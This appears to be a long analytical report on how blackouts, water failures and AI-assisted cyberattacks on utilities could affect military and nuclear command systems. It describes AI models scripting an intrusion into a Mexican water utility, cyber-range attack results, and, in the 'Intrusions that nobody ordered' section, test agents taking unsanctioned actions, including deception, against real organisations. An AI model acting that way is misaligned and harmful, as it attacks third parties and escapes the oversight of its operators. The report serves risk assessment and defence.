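Water systems depend on electricity, and many power stations need water for cooling. Natural gas and electricity also depend on each other. Gas fuels many power stations, and the compressors and controls that move gas through pipelines increasingly run on electricity. Stockton and Paczkowski point out that a blackout can therefore cut off the fuel that operators need to end it. They also warn against treating a base's gas-fired generators as a secure supply without checking the pipeline.

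A base that generates its own electricity can still lose its water supply or its staff. According to Emanuel and colleagues, about 70% of American military personnel and their families live in civilian communities. Converge Strategies (2024), Rickerson's firm, found that failures at water, gas and other utilities, and in military families' homes, worsened power outages at more than a dozen bases.

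Stored water and fuel delay these effects, so an assessor has to work out when each will run out. In the invented country, the water plant has 48 hours of generator fuel, the town's tanks hold 12 hours of water, and a blackout lasts 96 hours. The figures here and in the rest of the example are illustrative.

Suppose an attacker also disables the plant's automatic controls, as attackers have done to power companies in Ukraine. Staff need six hours to set up the plant to run by hand, and they keep the generator off until it is ready. They can then meet normal demand, but the same fuel lasts only 32 hours because the automatic controls no longer adjust the pumps.

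| Hours after the blackout (illustrative) | Controls working | Controls disabled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Generator starts and the plant keeps running | Plant stops and the town uses stored water |
| 6 | Plant running | Staff start the plant by hand |
| 38 | Plant running | Fuel runs out |
| 44 | Plant running | Stored water runs out |
| 48 | Fuel runs out | No water |
| 60 | Stored water runs out | No water |
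| 96 | Mains power and water return | Mains power returns and staff begin a restart |
| 102 | Normal supply | Water returns |
| Time without water | 36 hours | 58 hours |

If the attacker disables the controls while mains power is on, nobody loses water, because the tanks cover the six hours that staff need. The blackout alone leaves the town without water for 36 hours, but the blackout and the loss of the controls together leave it without water for 58. Assessing the two separately would miss the extra 22 hours.

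The warning centre is even worse off, although its own tank holds 48 hours of cooling water. If the controls work, mains water stops at hour 60 and returns at hour 96, so the tank never empties. If the controls are down, mains water stops at hour 44, the tank is empty by hour 92, and the centre has no cooling water until hour 102. The centre therefore loses cooling water only when a blackout is combined with disabled controls, and this happens almost four days after the attack, when analysts may no longer connect the loss to it.

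The result depends mainly on the assumption that running the plant by hand uses extra fuel. If it didn't, the town would be without water for 42 hours, only six more than with working controls, and the warning centre would never run short. The assessor should therefore ask the plant's staff whether they have ever run it by hand and how much fuel that takes.

A safeguard such as a fuel delivery also needs testing against the combination. If a truck fills the generator's tank at hour 40 and the controls work, the town never runs out of water. If the controls are down, the fuel runs out two hours before the truck arrives, staff have to restart the plant by hand, and the town goes without water for a total of 26 hours.

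### Shared suppliers

A map of physical connections alone would miss a shared supplier, which can cause several systems to fail at once. In the 2018 version of the mission assurance paper, Stockton and Paczkowski warn that many American utilities use the same standard grid components, so one attacker who tampered with a component could cause very widespread failures.

Telecommunications companies are probably the most important shared suppliers, because grid operators need to reach their crews and substations during a blackout and some nuclear command links run over commercial lines. The Electricity Advisory Committee's *Resilient Communication Systems* (2025), written to advise the Energy Department, argued that commercial networks designed for the mass market can't meet utilities' requirements for availability, speed of response and security. The committee was urging support for private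 utility networks, so it had a reason to stress these weaknesses, but its concern is reasonable. Phone masts also need electricity, so a blackout may disable a network just when a utility needs it to restore power. The Defense Science Board rated communications as probably the best prepared of the four sectors it studied, though it found that the Pentagon's involvement with the sector had lapsed.

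A utility may depend on satellites even if it has never bought a satellite service. Navigation satellites, for example, broadcast precise time, which phone networks and some grid instruments use to stay synchronized. The assessor therefore has to ask where the utility's clocks get their time.

A cloud company rents computing and storage to many customers from the same data centres. Moving to the cloud can make each customer more reliable, because a large provider has more spare equipment and security staff than a small water company could afford. But it also makes customers more likely to fail at the same time. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world within hours. CrowdStrike is a software supplier, but a failure at a cloud provider would follow the same pattern. Two customers may share a provider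 even if one or both use it only indirectly, through a billing or monitoring product that runs on its servers.

A flaw in a shared AI model is harder to notice than a cloud outage, because the same wrong answer in several organisations may look like confirmation. Suppose an intelligence office and a grid control room each use an AI tool to judge whether an outage is an attack, and each tool is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, both tools are wrong in 0.25% of cases. If half of each tool's errors come from a flaw in one shared model that misleads both at once, both are wrong in about 2.6% of cases, roughly ten times as often. An official who took their agreement as strong evidence would be trusting it too much.

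Using different models would reduce this risk, but developers train many models on similar data, so they may still make some of the same mistakes. The assessor should ask each organisation which model its AI products are built on and whether one update reaches all users at the same time. A product's brand name may not reveal the underlying model. There is little evidence on how many utilities and military offices share a model, so any figure is a guess until the organisations answer.

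### Gaps in the public evidence

Governments keep much of this information secret because a complete map would help an attacker choose targets. Stockton and Paczkowski wrote in 2018 that no comprehensive unclassified overview of threats to these military dependencies existed. RAND's *Defending the Homeland Against Critical Infrastructure Attacks* (2024) used a hypothetical campaign to examine an attack with cascading effects.

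Besides secrecy, assessors face a culture in which bases avoid admitting gaps, according to Santos. Some of Santos's interviewees mentioned reports of unmet goals that never reached senior leaders. U.S. law requires the Pentagon to report to Congress every year on energy resilience, but these reports can be no better than what bases disclose. An assessor should mark a missing backup time as "unknown", since readers could easily take a blank cell on a map to mean there is no problem. People with security clearance can sometimes help without revealing details, for example by confirming whether two functions share a supplier.

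The clearest public case outside the United States also involves an American base. After a failed coup in July 2016, the Turkish government cut commercial power to Incirlik Air Base for nearly a week. The base switched to backup generators but flew fewer missions, and Stockton and Paczkowski cite a study that concluded a longer outage would have stopped flights altogether. Because the outage came from a government decision and not an equipment failure, a map of what bases abroad depend on has to include the host government's decisions. A separate study they cite still recommended that American bases abroad consider using local grids, even unreliable ones, because doing so saves fuel and lets a base hold out longer.

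None of this shows how Russian, Chinese, Indian or Pakistani nuclear forces get their power and water, and an assessor shouldn't fill the gaps with American figures. A force that relies on mobile launchers, for instance, might depend less on mains supply and more on fuel, roads and radio. The mapping procedure would be the same, but the shared needs could be quite different.

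## Estimating what AI adds to attacks on power and water systems

An assessor can use a dependency map to work out how far a failure would spread, but also needs to know how likely an attacker is to cause one. That estimate should start from what attackers have achieved without AI, because uplift is a change from that baseline. AI could change any of these quantities:

- *Speed*: how long an attacker takes to get from a first foothold to a physical effect.
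- *Number of capable attackers*: how many groups have the skill to try.
- *Chance of physical effect*: how likely an attempt is to stop a pump, open a breaker or cut off customers.

Evidence about one quantity may be of little use in estimating the others. For example, a tool that halves the time needed to explore an office network doesn't help an attacker who can't get from that network into the control system.

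### What attackers have achieved without AI

Cyberattacks have caused blackouts at least three times, all in Ukraine. In December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three regional power companies, and about 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. A year later, malware shut down a substation near Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the city's supply for roughly an hour. Staff restored power both times by switching to manual control. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks. The security company Mandiant described a third attack, in October 2022, which coincided with missile strikes on Ukraine's infrastructure. The 2015 attackers were inside the companies' networks for at least six months beforehand, so a skilled state team needed months of work to cause an outage of a few hours.

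The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025 had more targets but less effect. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by Poland's national computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, describes coordinated sabotage, during snowstorms and low temperatures, of more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating. Security software at the heat plant blocked the malicious program before it could destroy data. CERT Polska concluded that the grid would have stayed stable even if all the farms had stopped generating.

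In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* disclosed a more successful attack on the same morning. At a smaller heat and power plant serving about 50,000 people, the attackers stopped a steam turbine and the equipment that treats the plant's process water. Operators reloaded their backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. Staff first assumed that contractors doing maintenance had made a mistake, but CERT Polska investigated the shutdown as a possible attack because it knew of similar events. The attackers had reached the plant through a mobile data network that also served a wind farm, which is the kind of hidden link a dependency map should record.

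In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had entered the office networks of American energy, water, communications and transport organisations and kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt physical systems in a crisis or war with the United States, which China denies. There is no public evidence that the group has caused an outage. But an attacker that already has access can wait for a crisis to use it, which is a reason to estimate the probability of a blackout during a crisis as well above the yearly average.

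Attacks on water systems have been more frequent and mostly smaller. In November 2023, a group that American agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff switched to manual control, and customers did not lose water. Two months later, hackers caused a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, to overflow.

In a much larger campaign in July 2026, hackers targeted about 30 water systems in Minnesota in a single night and morning, according to Lyngaas (2026), in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states*. Across the wider campaign, some utilities told customers to boil their water and some ran their plants by hand, but nobody reported contamination. Turan (2026), in *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota*, cites a federal notice that describes disrupted facilities in at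 least seven states, with pressure loss and flooding among the effects. Pressure loss can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, as Engadget's *Cyberattacks hit water facilities in seven states across the US* (2026) explains. By August, at least 12 states had reported attacks, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026). The attackers used the simple method of looking for controllers that utilities had left open to the internet.

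| Attack | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | Up to six hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | About a fifth of the city's supply failed | About an hour |
| Muleshoe, Texas, January 2024 | A water tank overflowed | Less than an hour |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, December 2025 | A turbine and water treatment stopped, but customers noticed nothing | A short outage |
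| British gas-turbine plant, 2026 | The plant went offline | Four days |

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes the British case and reports that nobody has publicly attributed that case or the American water attacks to AI. Investigators might not notice if an attacker had used AI for routine programming, so we can rule out AI only in the older cases.

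As far as public accounts show, no attack in the table left customers without power or water for a full day, but the water-plant example assumed a 96-hour blackout. An assessor who keeps that figure has to explain what would prolong the outage, such as a winter storm or damage to equipment that takes weeks to replace. Even a shorter outage would last long enough for a leader to misread it.

Attribution takes longer than most of these outages lasted. American officials treated Iran, then at war with the United States, as one suspect in the water campaign, but they worried that another party might be posing as Iran. More than three weeks after the first attacks, Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, still described the Iranian link as suspected. In the Polish case, CERT Polska's evidence pointed to a group that analysts link to Russia's Federal Security Service,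 but the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attack to a different group with moderate confidence (The Hacker News, 2026). The crisis in the invented example lasts four weeks, so it could easily end before anyone knew who had caused the blackout.

### The Monterrey water utility

The best-documented case of an attacker using AI against a utility is a January 2026 intrusion in Monterrey, Mexico, which Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes in detail. An unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security, another security company, recovered a large collection of the attacker's material and asked Dragos to examine the part that concerned Monterrey's water and drainage utility. Dragos analysed more than 350 artifacts, most of them malicious scripts that AI models had written.

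The attacker used two commercial products, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and corrected the tools. The GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. One of Claude's programs was 17,000 lines long and used only publicly known techniques. Another, for controlling compromised machines, went from a basic version to a professional one in two days.

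After entering the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between the plant's control systems and the office network. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment or real knowledge of it, and had given Claude no background on the subject. Claude still identified the gateway, rated it a valuable target and studied the manufacturer's documentation. It then ran a large automated password-guessing attack, which failed. Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had got into the control network.

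Dragos concluded that the models gave the attacker no new capability specific to industrial systems. The models sped up familiar methods and made OT more visible to an attacker already inside the office network. The company also said it does not see AI carrying out disruptive attacks on its own in the intrusions it investigates. Dragos sells OT security, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Its statement about the limits of AI runs against that interest and therefore deserves more trust than its warnings. However, a company whose products are designed to counter familiar methods might also want to say that attackers still use them.

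The case is good evidence that AI can speed up attacks. Claude found the gateway within hours of gaining access to the network, and Dragos says the same work usually takes considerably longer by hand. That comparison is an expert's judgement, since nobody timed a human doing the same task. The case also suggests that AI can increase the number of capable attackers, because someone with no OT skills got as far as trying to enter a control network. It gives no reason to raise the estimated chance of a physical effect, because an ordinary password stopped the attack.

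One case can't show how common such attempts are. This one became public because researchers found the attacker's files, and attackers who protect their files better would leave less to find.

### Results from simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges to measure how far an AI model can carry an attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company's office network, and AISI estimates that its 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

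In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It never finished Cooling Tower, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* cautions against reading much into that failure, because the model got stuck in the range's office-network sections. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The newer version could therefore do the industrial steps too, but its improvement on Cooling Tower may come mostly from better office-network skills, since the earlier version got stuck in those sections.

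AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, is another office network, despite its name. It represents a company doing commercial research and took five months to design, build and secure. Its defences are much stronger than those of The Last Ones, and its designers planted no route for an attacker to find. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, perhaps for the fastest run.

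The most direct evidence on industrial equipment comes from Booz Allen, a contractor that sells security services. It had AI models attack a mock factory with real controllers, sensors and a robotic arm. Help Net Security reports that the models met all eight of the company's objectives, the last of which was to take control of the arm and move it. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The models mostly used default passwords and the equipment's normal commands. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but a single run combined work that used to take several specialists days.

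The Booz Allen result is a reason to raise the estimated chance of a physical effect somewhat, because it shows that models can carry an attack through to moving machinery in a laboratory. However, the models had to wait for a person's approval before each physical action, and the testbed represented a factory rather than a substation or a water plant. Booz Allen also chose the objectives and has a commercial interest in the result.

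### Why a test score is not a real success rate

Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on the Cooling Tower range. With so few attempts, its true success rate on the range could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The result also does not mean that a real attack on a power station would work 30% of the time.

A larger problem is that the model starts inside the network, which a real attacker would first have to get into. AISI also notes that its two earlier ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. In a real company, an alarm might lead someone to disconnect the attacker halfway through, and a careful attacker would have to work more slowly to avoid that. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff, human or AI, to respond. A mistake in its router settings also gave the models a better starting position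 than AISI intended.

In some ways, the tests are harder than real attacks. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many working networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned that the result doesn't prove AI could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any well-protected organisation. AISI thinks the model could do better with a larger budget or human guidance.

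Accounting for the missing steps can greatly lower the estimated chance of a successful attack. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting into a utility's network and a 25% chance that its staff don't stop the attack in time. If the range result of 30% held for the remaining work, the overall chance of success would be 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.30, or 1.5%. The first two numbers are illustrative, and the assessor would need evidence about the particular utility to replace them.

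An attacker who doesn't mind which target fails can succeed often even with a low success rate per target. With 30 independent attempts at the illustrative 1.5% rate, the chance of at least one success is about 36%. If all 30 utilities use the same equipment with the same flaw, the attempts are not independent, so at least one success becomes less likely but many successes on the same day become more likely.

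In the invented crisis, the base loses mains power only if the attack succeeds against the grid company that serves it, so the figure for a single target is the relevant one. The 36% would matter for the background to the crisis, because several water failures elsewhere in the country could make a leader readier to believe that the blackout at the base was part of one coordinated attack.

### How quickly attackers get the same models

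The developers of the strongest models can refuse dangerous requests, monitor users and block accounts. AISI tested with those protections switched off. Most attackers can't switch them off, so a result for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't mean that anyone with $168 could repeat it.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from short tasks that test one skill at a time, and the 7-month figure comes from cyber ranges, where AISI has less data.

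In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished The Last Ones once in 10 attempts, while the best closed models finished it 6 and 7 times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent the attempts. An open-weight model had therefore matched Mythos Preview's first success on that range little more than three months later, though it was much less reliable.

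If the lag stays between 4 and 7 months, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. This extrapolation is uncertain because the lag has already changed once, and AISI says it may change again.

The lag may be longer for industrial targets. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the security company Frenos asked 10 models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. Three commercial models produced workable plans about 90% of the time, while the best open-weight model did so 36.2% of the time. The plans sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have, and carrying out a plan is much harder than writing one. Frenos also sells security products, so it may benefit from alarming results.

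Open-weight models mainly increase the number of capable attackers. A small group without operational technology specialists gains more from a free model than a state that can already keep its access to a utility for five years.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

An AI agent can break into a system that its operators never told it to attack. In 2026, AISI ran seven models through 122 attempts on two cyber ranges, and some agents went beyond the simulated networks. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions involving real people and organisations, taken by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI said it knew of no real-world harm. According to DataCentreNews UK, it explained that an agent had kept pursuing its assigned objective and had tried routes its operators had not intended, including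 deception. AISI contained the incident within about an hour.

OpenAI has acknowledged incidents of this kind in tests by outside evaluators, and says the tests used weaker safeguards and did not reflect ordinary use. It treats these incidents as separate from the July 2026 attack that its own agents carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation.

These cases support the earlier point that an intrusion into a military network may happen without any state intending it. AISI could stop its agents quickly because it knew it was running them, but another operator might not realise in time that it needed to warn anyone. The scenarios can include a similar intrusion into nuclear systems as a possibility, but there is no public sign that any of these agents reached a missile-warning network.

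As more attackers become capable of serious intrusions, a leader should be less confident that a rival state is behind any given one. Suppose the rival is responsible for 8 of every 10 serious intrusions into a country's critical networks. If AI triples the number that come from everyone else, from 2 to 6, while the rival's stays at 8, the rival's share falls to 8 in 14, or 57%. A leader who still assumed 80% would be too quick to blame the rival.

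### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first. The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a trial of AI models in public-sector defence. Its teams searched public government code and made 407 security findings, according to Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications*. Some of these flaws could have let an attacker bypass a login or run programs remotely. In a two-week exercise, AISI found and fixed several real faults in a test version of its own research platform. Neither trial shows how many attacks the repairs will prevent.

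Models seem worse at watching over a live network. SecurityBrief US reports that in a benchmark by the security company Simbian, current models fell well short of working as defenders without human help.

Utilities will probably benefit less than software companies, because finding a flaw helps only if someone can install the fix, and installing fixes in operational technology (OT) is slow. If a plant's next maintenance shutdown is a year away, a warning of 4 to 7 months before attackers get an equivalent model is too short.

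Industrial operators also react slowly compared with the fastest test attacks. In a survey of more than 330 industrial security professionals, summarised in SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025), respondents reported detecting almost half of incidents within 24 hours, but 19% of incidents took more than a month to fix fully. An attacker who could repeat Booz Allen's 16-minute run at a real plant would finish long before most of these defenders noticed.

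Some defences work however fast the attacker is. The American agencies that responded to the 2026 water attacks told utilities to take controllers off the open internet and to keep the ability to run their plants by hand. Manual operation helped in Ukraine and in the American water attacks, although it may use up a plant's fuel sooner, as in the earlier illustrative example. SANS found that regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly half the financial losses and safety effects. Regulated sites may differ in other ways, such as size and budget, so regulation may not explain the whole difference.

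Over the next year or two, AI will probably help attackers more than defenders at plants with old equipment and internet-facing controllers. It may help defenders more at organisations that can fix their software within days. An assessor can tell which kind of organisation supplies a particular base by asking the supplier how long it took to install its last urgent security update.

### Using the evidence in an estimate

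Assessors should record which quantity each piece of evidence supports, because a strong result for one quantity can easily lead them to raise their estimate of another without justification.

| Evidence | Speed | Number of capable attackers | Chance of physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past attacks | Months of preparation in Ukraine | State groups for blackouts, less skilled groups for exposed water controllers | Best available baseline |
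| Monterrey | Strong evidence of faster exploration | Some evidence of an increase | No evidence of an increase |
| The Last Ones and Zero Energy | Strong evidence for office networks | Some evidence, from low costs | Very little |
| Cooling Tower and Booz Allen | Some evidence for industrial networks | Little | Some evidence, without active defenders |
| Open-weight lag | Little | Strong evidence of an increase | Little |
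| Unintended intrusions | Little | Adds intruders with no hostile sponsor | No evidence of an increase |
| Defenders' use of AI | Faster discovery of flaws | Little | Could reduce it where owners install fixes quickly |

In the invented example, the joint estimate was very sensitive to the conditional probability of a blackout in a crisis, which depends partly on how fast attackers can prepare. If preparation takes six months, only an attacker who already has access can strike during a four-week crisis, but if it takes days, an attacker can begin after the crisis starts. The attackers at the smaller Polish plant took only 11 days from their first search for a way in to the sabotage, with no reported help from AI, so four weeks can be enough. Faster preparation would therefore make the most difference for groups that lack both the Polish attackers' skill and Volt Typhoon's standing access.

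The number of capable attackers should go up, but more for some targets than for others. Most new attackers would probably look for whatever is easiest to break into, as the hackers in Minnesota did, and few would have a reason to choose the substation that supplies a nuclear base. The assessor can therefore raise the probability of water and power failures somewhere in the country by more than the probability of a blackout at the base.

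The estimated chance that an attack has a physical effect should stay close to the historical baseline, with more uncertainty above it than below. A confirmed case in which AI helped attackers shut down a real plant would justify a larger increase. The estimate should also be dated, because AI cyber capabilities are improving quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded the faster trend.

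## Tracing how an intrusion into nuclear command systems could affect decisions

When hackers attack a utility, customers and investigators usually find out, so an assessor can start from a record of real attacks. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) has no comparable public record, so an assessor has to work from what each function does, what its operators would notice if someone interfered with it, and what a leader would then hear.

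### What leaders would see

An intruder could copy information from an NC3 system, stop the system working or change its data.

| Function | Intruder spies on it | Intruder disables it | Intruder feeds it false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warning | Normal displays, and perhaps later a report of a break-in | Gaps in coverage | An attack that isn't happening, or calm during a real one |
| Decision support | Normal briefings, which the rival may also be reading | Missing advisers, maps or assessments | A clear briefing that is wrong |
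| Orders to forces | Normal message traffic | Units that don't acknowledge messages | Wrong reports of which forces are ready, or a false order that authentication should reject |

Spying on a nuclear command system leaves all its functions working, so the danger comes mainly when someone discovers it. Spies and saboteurs break in by the same methods, and a defender who finds an intruder's software often can't tell whether it will later cause damage. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, gives the example of Stuxnet, which gathered information about Iran's enrichment plant before interfering with its equipment. He adds that an intruder might only want to confirm that a rival's deterrent works, which would usually make both sides safer. However, the rival has no way to check that motive.

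Operators normally notice when a function is disabled. If a radar goes blank, they know what they have lost and can turn to satellites. But a skilled attacker might hide the loss of a link that carries orders, and the country's leaders would then overestimate how usable their forces were.

False data is harder to notice than an outage because screens and phones still work. It could prompt a country to strike first by showing an attack that isn't happening, or hide a real attack until too little time remains to respond.

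In the invented crisis, operators have found signs of a break-in but no malfunction, which suggests spying. But the leader can't rule out that the intruder has changed data nobody has checked, and the blackout at the base makes sabotage seem more likely. The assessor should ask what evidence would distinguish spying from sabotage and how long staff would need to get it. If the investigation takes three days and the leader has to decide within an hour, the evidence will come too late.

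### Systems with both nuclear and conventional uses

In 2018, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made the best-known argument about entanglement, the use of the same systems for nuclear and other purposes. In a conventional war between the United States and China or Russia, each side would have good reason to attack the satellites and communication links that guide the other's conventional forces. Some of those systems also carry nuclear warnings and orders, so the attacks could badly degrade nuclear command even if neither side meant to target it. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) quotes Acton's warning that Chinese or Russian attacks on American systems could also lead to escalation.

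According to Lindsay, the leader of the country under attack might draw any of these conclusions:

- The enemy is preparing a nuclear strike.
- The country's own nuclear forces may soon be unusable.
- The chance to destroy the enemy's weapons before they are launched is slipping away.

A belief that the enemy is preparing to strike may be mistaken, and better information about the enemy's intentions could correct it. The other two conclusions may be accurate whatever the enemy intends, because the links really are failing. Backup links would help in those cases, but reassurance wouldn't help much.

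The hypothetical nuclear base also shares a power grid with civilians. A rival that attacked the grid to put pressure on the public could cut power to the base without knowing that the grid served it.

Some scholars, including Joseph Nye and Lindsay, have argued that shared systems can also encourage restraint, because an attacker may leave a network alone if damage to it would spread too far. This restraint depends on the attacker knowing what the network carries. Hiding a satellite's nuclear role makes it harder to target deliberately, but gives a rival less reason to spare it in a conventional war.

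### Advantages that have to stay secret

Acton's argument depends on the side effects of a conventional war. Erik Gartzke and Lindsay described a danger that could arise even if both leaders think clearly and every message arrives. Nuclear deterrence works by showing strength, as when a state tests a missile in public. A state that has secretly gained the ability to disable its rival's nuclear command can't reveal it, because the rival would then find and fix the weakness. Lindsay calls this the "cyber commitment problem".

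A simple bargaining example with illustrative numbers shows why the secret could lead to war. States A and B dispute a territory worth 100 units to each. Both expect that a war would split it evenly and that each side would lose 20 units in the fighting, so each would accept any settlement that gave it at least 30. Any deal that gives A between 30 and 70 units would therefore keep the peace.

Now suppose A secretly becomes able to block B's launch orders. A expects to gain 90 units from a war at a cost of 10, so it will not settle for less than 80. B does not know this and still demands at least 30, which leaves no more than 70 for A, so no deal satisfies both. If A could prove its advantage, B would accept far less, but the proof would also let B repair the flaw and end the advantage.

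Lindsay lists 21 ways in which cyber operations could raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and considers this one the most dangerous because even rational leaders could choose war. He concedes that its plausibility is debatable because hardened command systems are so difficult to disable, and he calls all 21 very unlikely. The attacker would also need great confidence in a method it could never fully test on the real target. If even one missile submarine still received its orders, A's cost of 10 units would be far too low an estimate. An overconfident attacker might start the war anyway, which Lindsay lists as a separate danger.

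Lindsay describes Canopy Wing, an American Cold War programme that aimed to degrade Soviet nuclear and conventional command. Warsaw Pact officials learned of it through espionage. Lindsay expects the risk to be greatest when a state with strong cyber forces faces one with a small arsenal and weak defences, as with the United States and North Korea.

In the hypothetical crisis, operators have found the intruder. This discovery may destroy any secret advantage, but it also makes a misreading possible. An assessor should therefore treat discovered and undiscovered intrusions as separate cases.

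### How the shape of a network affects the danger

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, thinks earlier writers paid too little attention to how nuclear networks are built. She describes networks in terms of nodes, which are points such as sensors or command posts, and hubs, which are nodes with many connections. A network that relies on a few hubs is efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can disable much of it. A network of many small nodes with several routes between them can keep working after losing many of its nodes.

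She combines this with entanglement to predict which route to nuclear use is most likely.

| | A few large hubs with few routes | Many small nodes with many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional systems shared | Inadvertent escalation | Accidental use |
| Nuclear and conventional systems separate | Deliberate escalation | Most resistant to cyberattack, but the most expensive and least efficient |

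Deliberate escalation depends on how certain the attacker is about what a strike will do. If a rival's nuclear command runs through a few hubs used only for that purpose, an attacker can be fairly sure what it is hitting and how much damage will follow, so a first strike looks more attractive. In an entangled or complicated network, nobody can be sure how far an attack will spread, which discourages a planned first strike but makes unintended effects more likely.

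Real systems mix these types. Modern warning networks have many kinds of sensor, and an attacker would need a different method for each, so Schneider expects attacks on individual sensors to achieve little. But the centres that process the sensors' data are becoming fewer and larger, partly because militaries are moving data to the cloud. There are few command centres by design, because each one adds a place from which an unauthorised order might come. Schneider considers command centres the hardest targets to reach and the most dangerous if an attacker succeeds.

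She also considers an attack on the electricity or cooling of a processing centre, as in the invented example. Generators and other backups should limit the damage, so such an attack would help only an enemy ready to strike soon. She concludes that it might increase pressure for deliberate nuclear use but is unlikely to cause inadvertent escalation. That conclusion seems too narrow. A leader who reasons the same way and sees the power fail at a warning centre during a crisis could infer that a strike is minutes or hours away, even if a storm caused the outage.

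Schneider warns most strongly about attacks on trust in data. An intruder can undermine that trust by altering a few reports, without disabling anything. Once operators find one false report, they may doubt all the others, especially if complex software has combined the data in ways they don't understand. Schneider considers these attacks more likely and more dangerous than attempts to shut a system down, particularly when forces are on alert and commanders have delegated some authority to crews.

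She calls the result accidental use. Under the definitions used here, though, a president who orders a launch because of false data has escalated inadvertently, since an authorised leader chose to launch.

Schneider's predictions come from network theory, and there is no case of nuclear use after a cyberattack to test them against. Distrust could also make leaders more careful. Schneider acknowledges that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, citing Cold War incidents and the results of wargames, including one with 580 players.

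### Evidence that cyber operations rarely escalate

Researchers who study cyber conflict more broadly are less worried. Schneider reviews their work, which includes large collections of cyber incidents, studies of hacking during conventional wars, wargames and survey experiments. These researchers found that crises with cyber operations were no more violent than others, and that the operations sometimes calmed a crisis.

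They offer several explanations. The physical damage is usually small and temporary, and a hack seems to provoke less anger than a bomb. Attackers also struggle to keep their access, which makes hacking a clumsy way to threaten someone. Lindsay adds that an intruder who wants to keep collecting information has a reason not to break anything.

This record is a good guide to ordinary intrusions but weaker evidence about NC3, because it contains no known case of a state disabling a rival's nuclear command in a crisis. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that hacking usually leads to escalation, but they think nuclear command may be an exception because hacking requires secrecy, which conflicts with the openness that deterrence depends on.

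An assessor can start from the record, which means the estimated chance that an intrusion alone leads to nuclear use should be extremely low. A higher estimate for the invented crisis needs a specific reason, such as the simultaneous blackout or the short time for a decision. Even then, the risk of nuclear use could rise or fall. Lindsay notes that a leader who realises command systems are failing might decide to end a crisis before losing more.

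### AI in warning and intelligence

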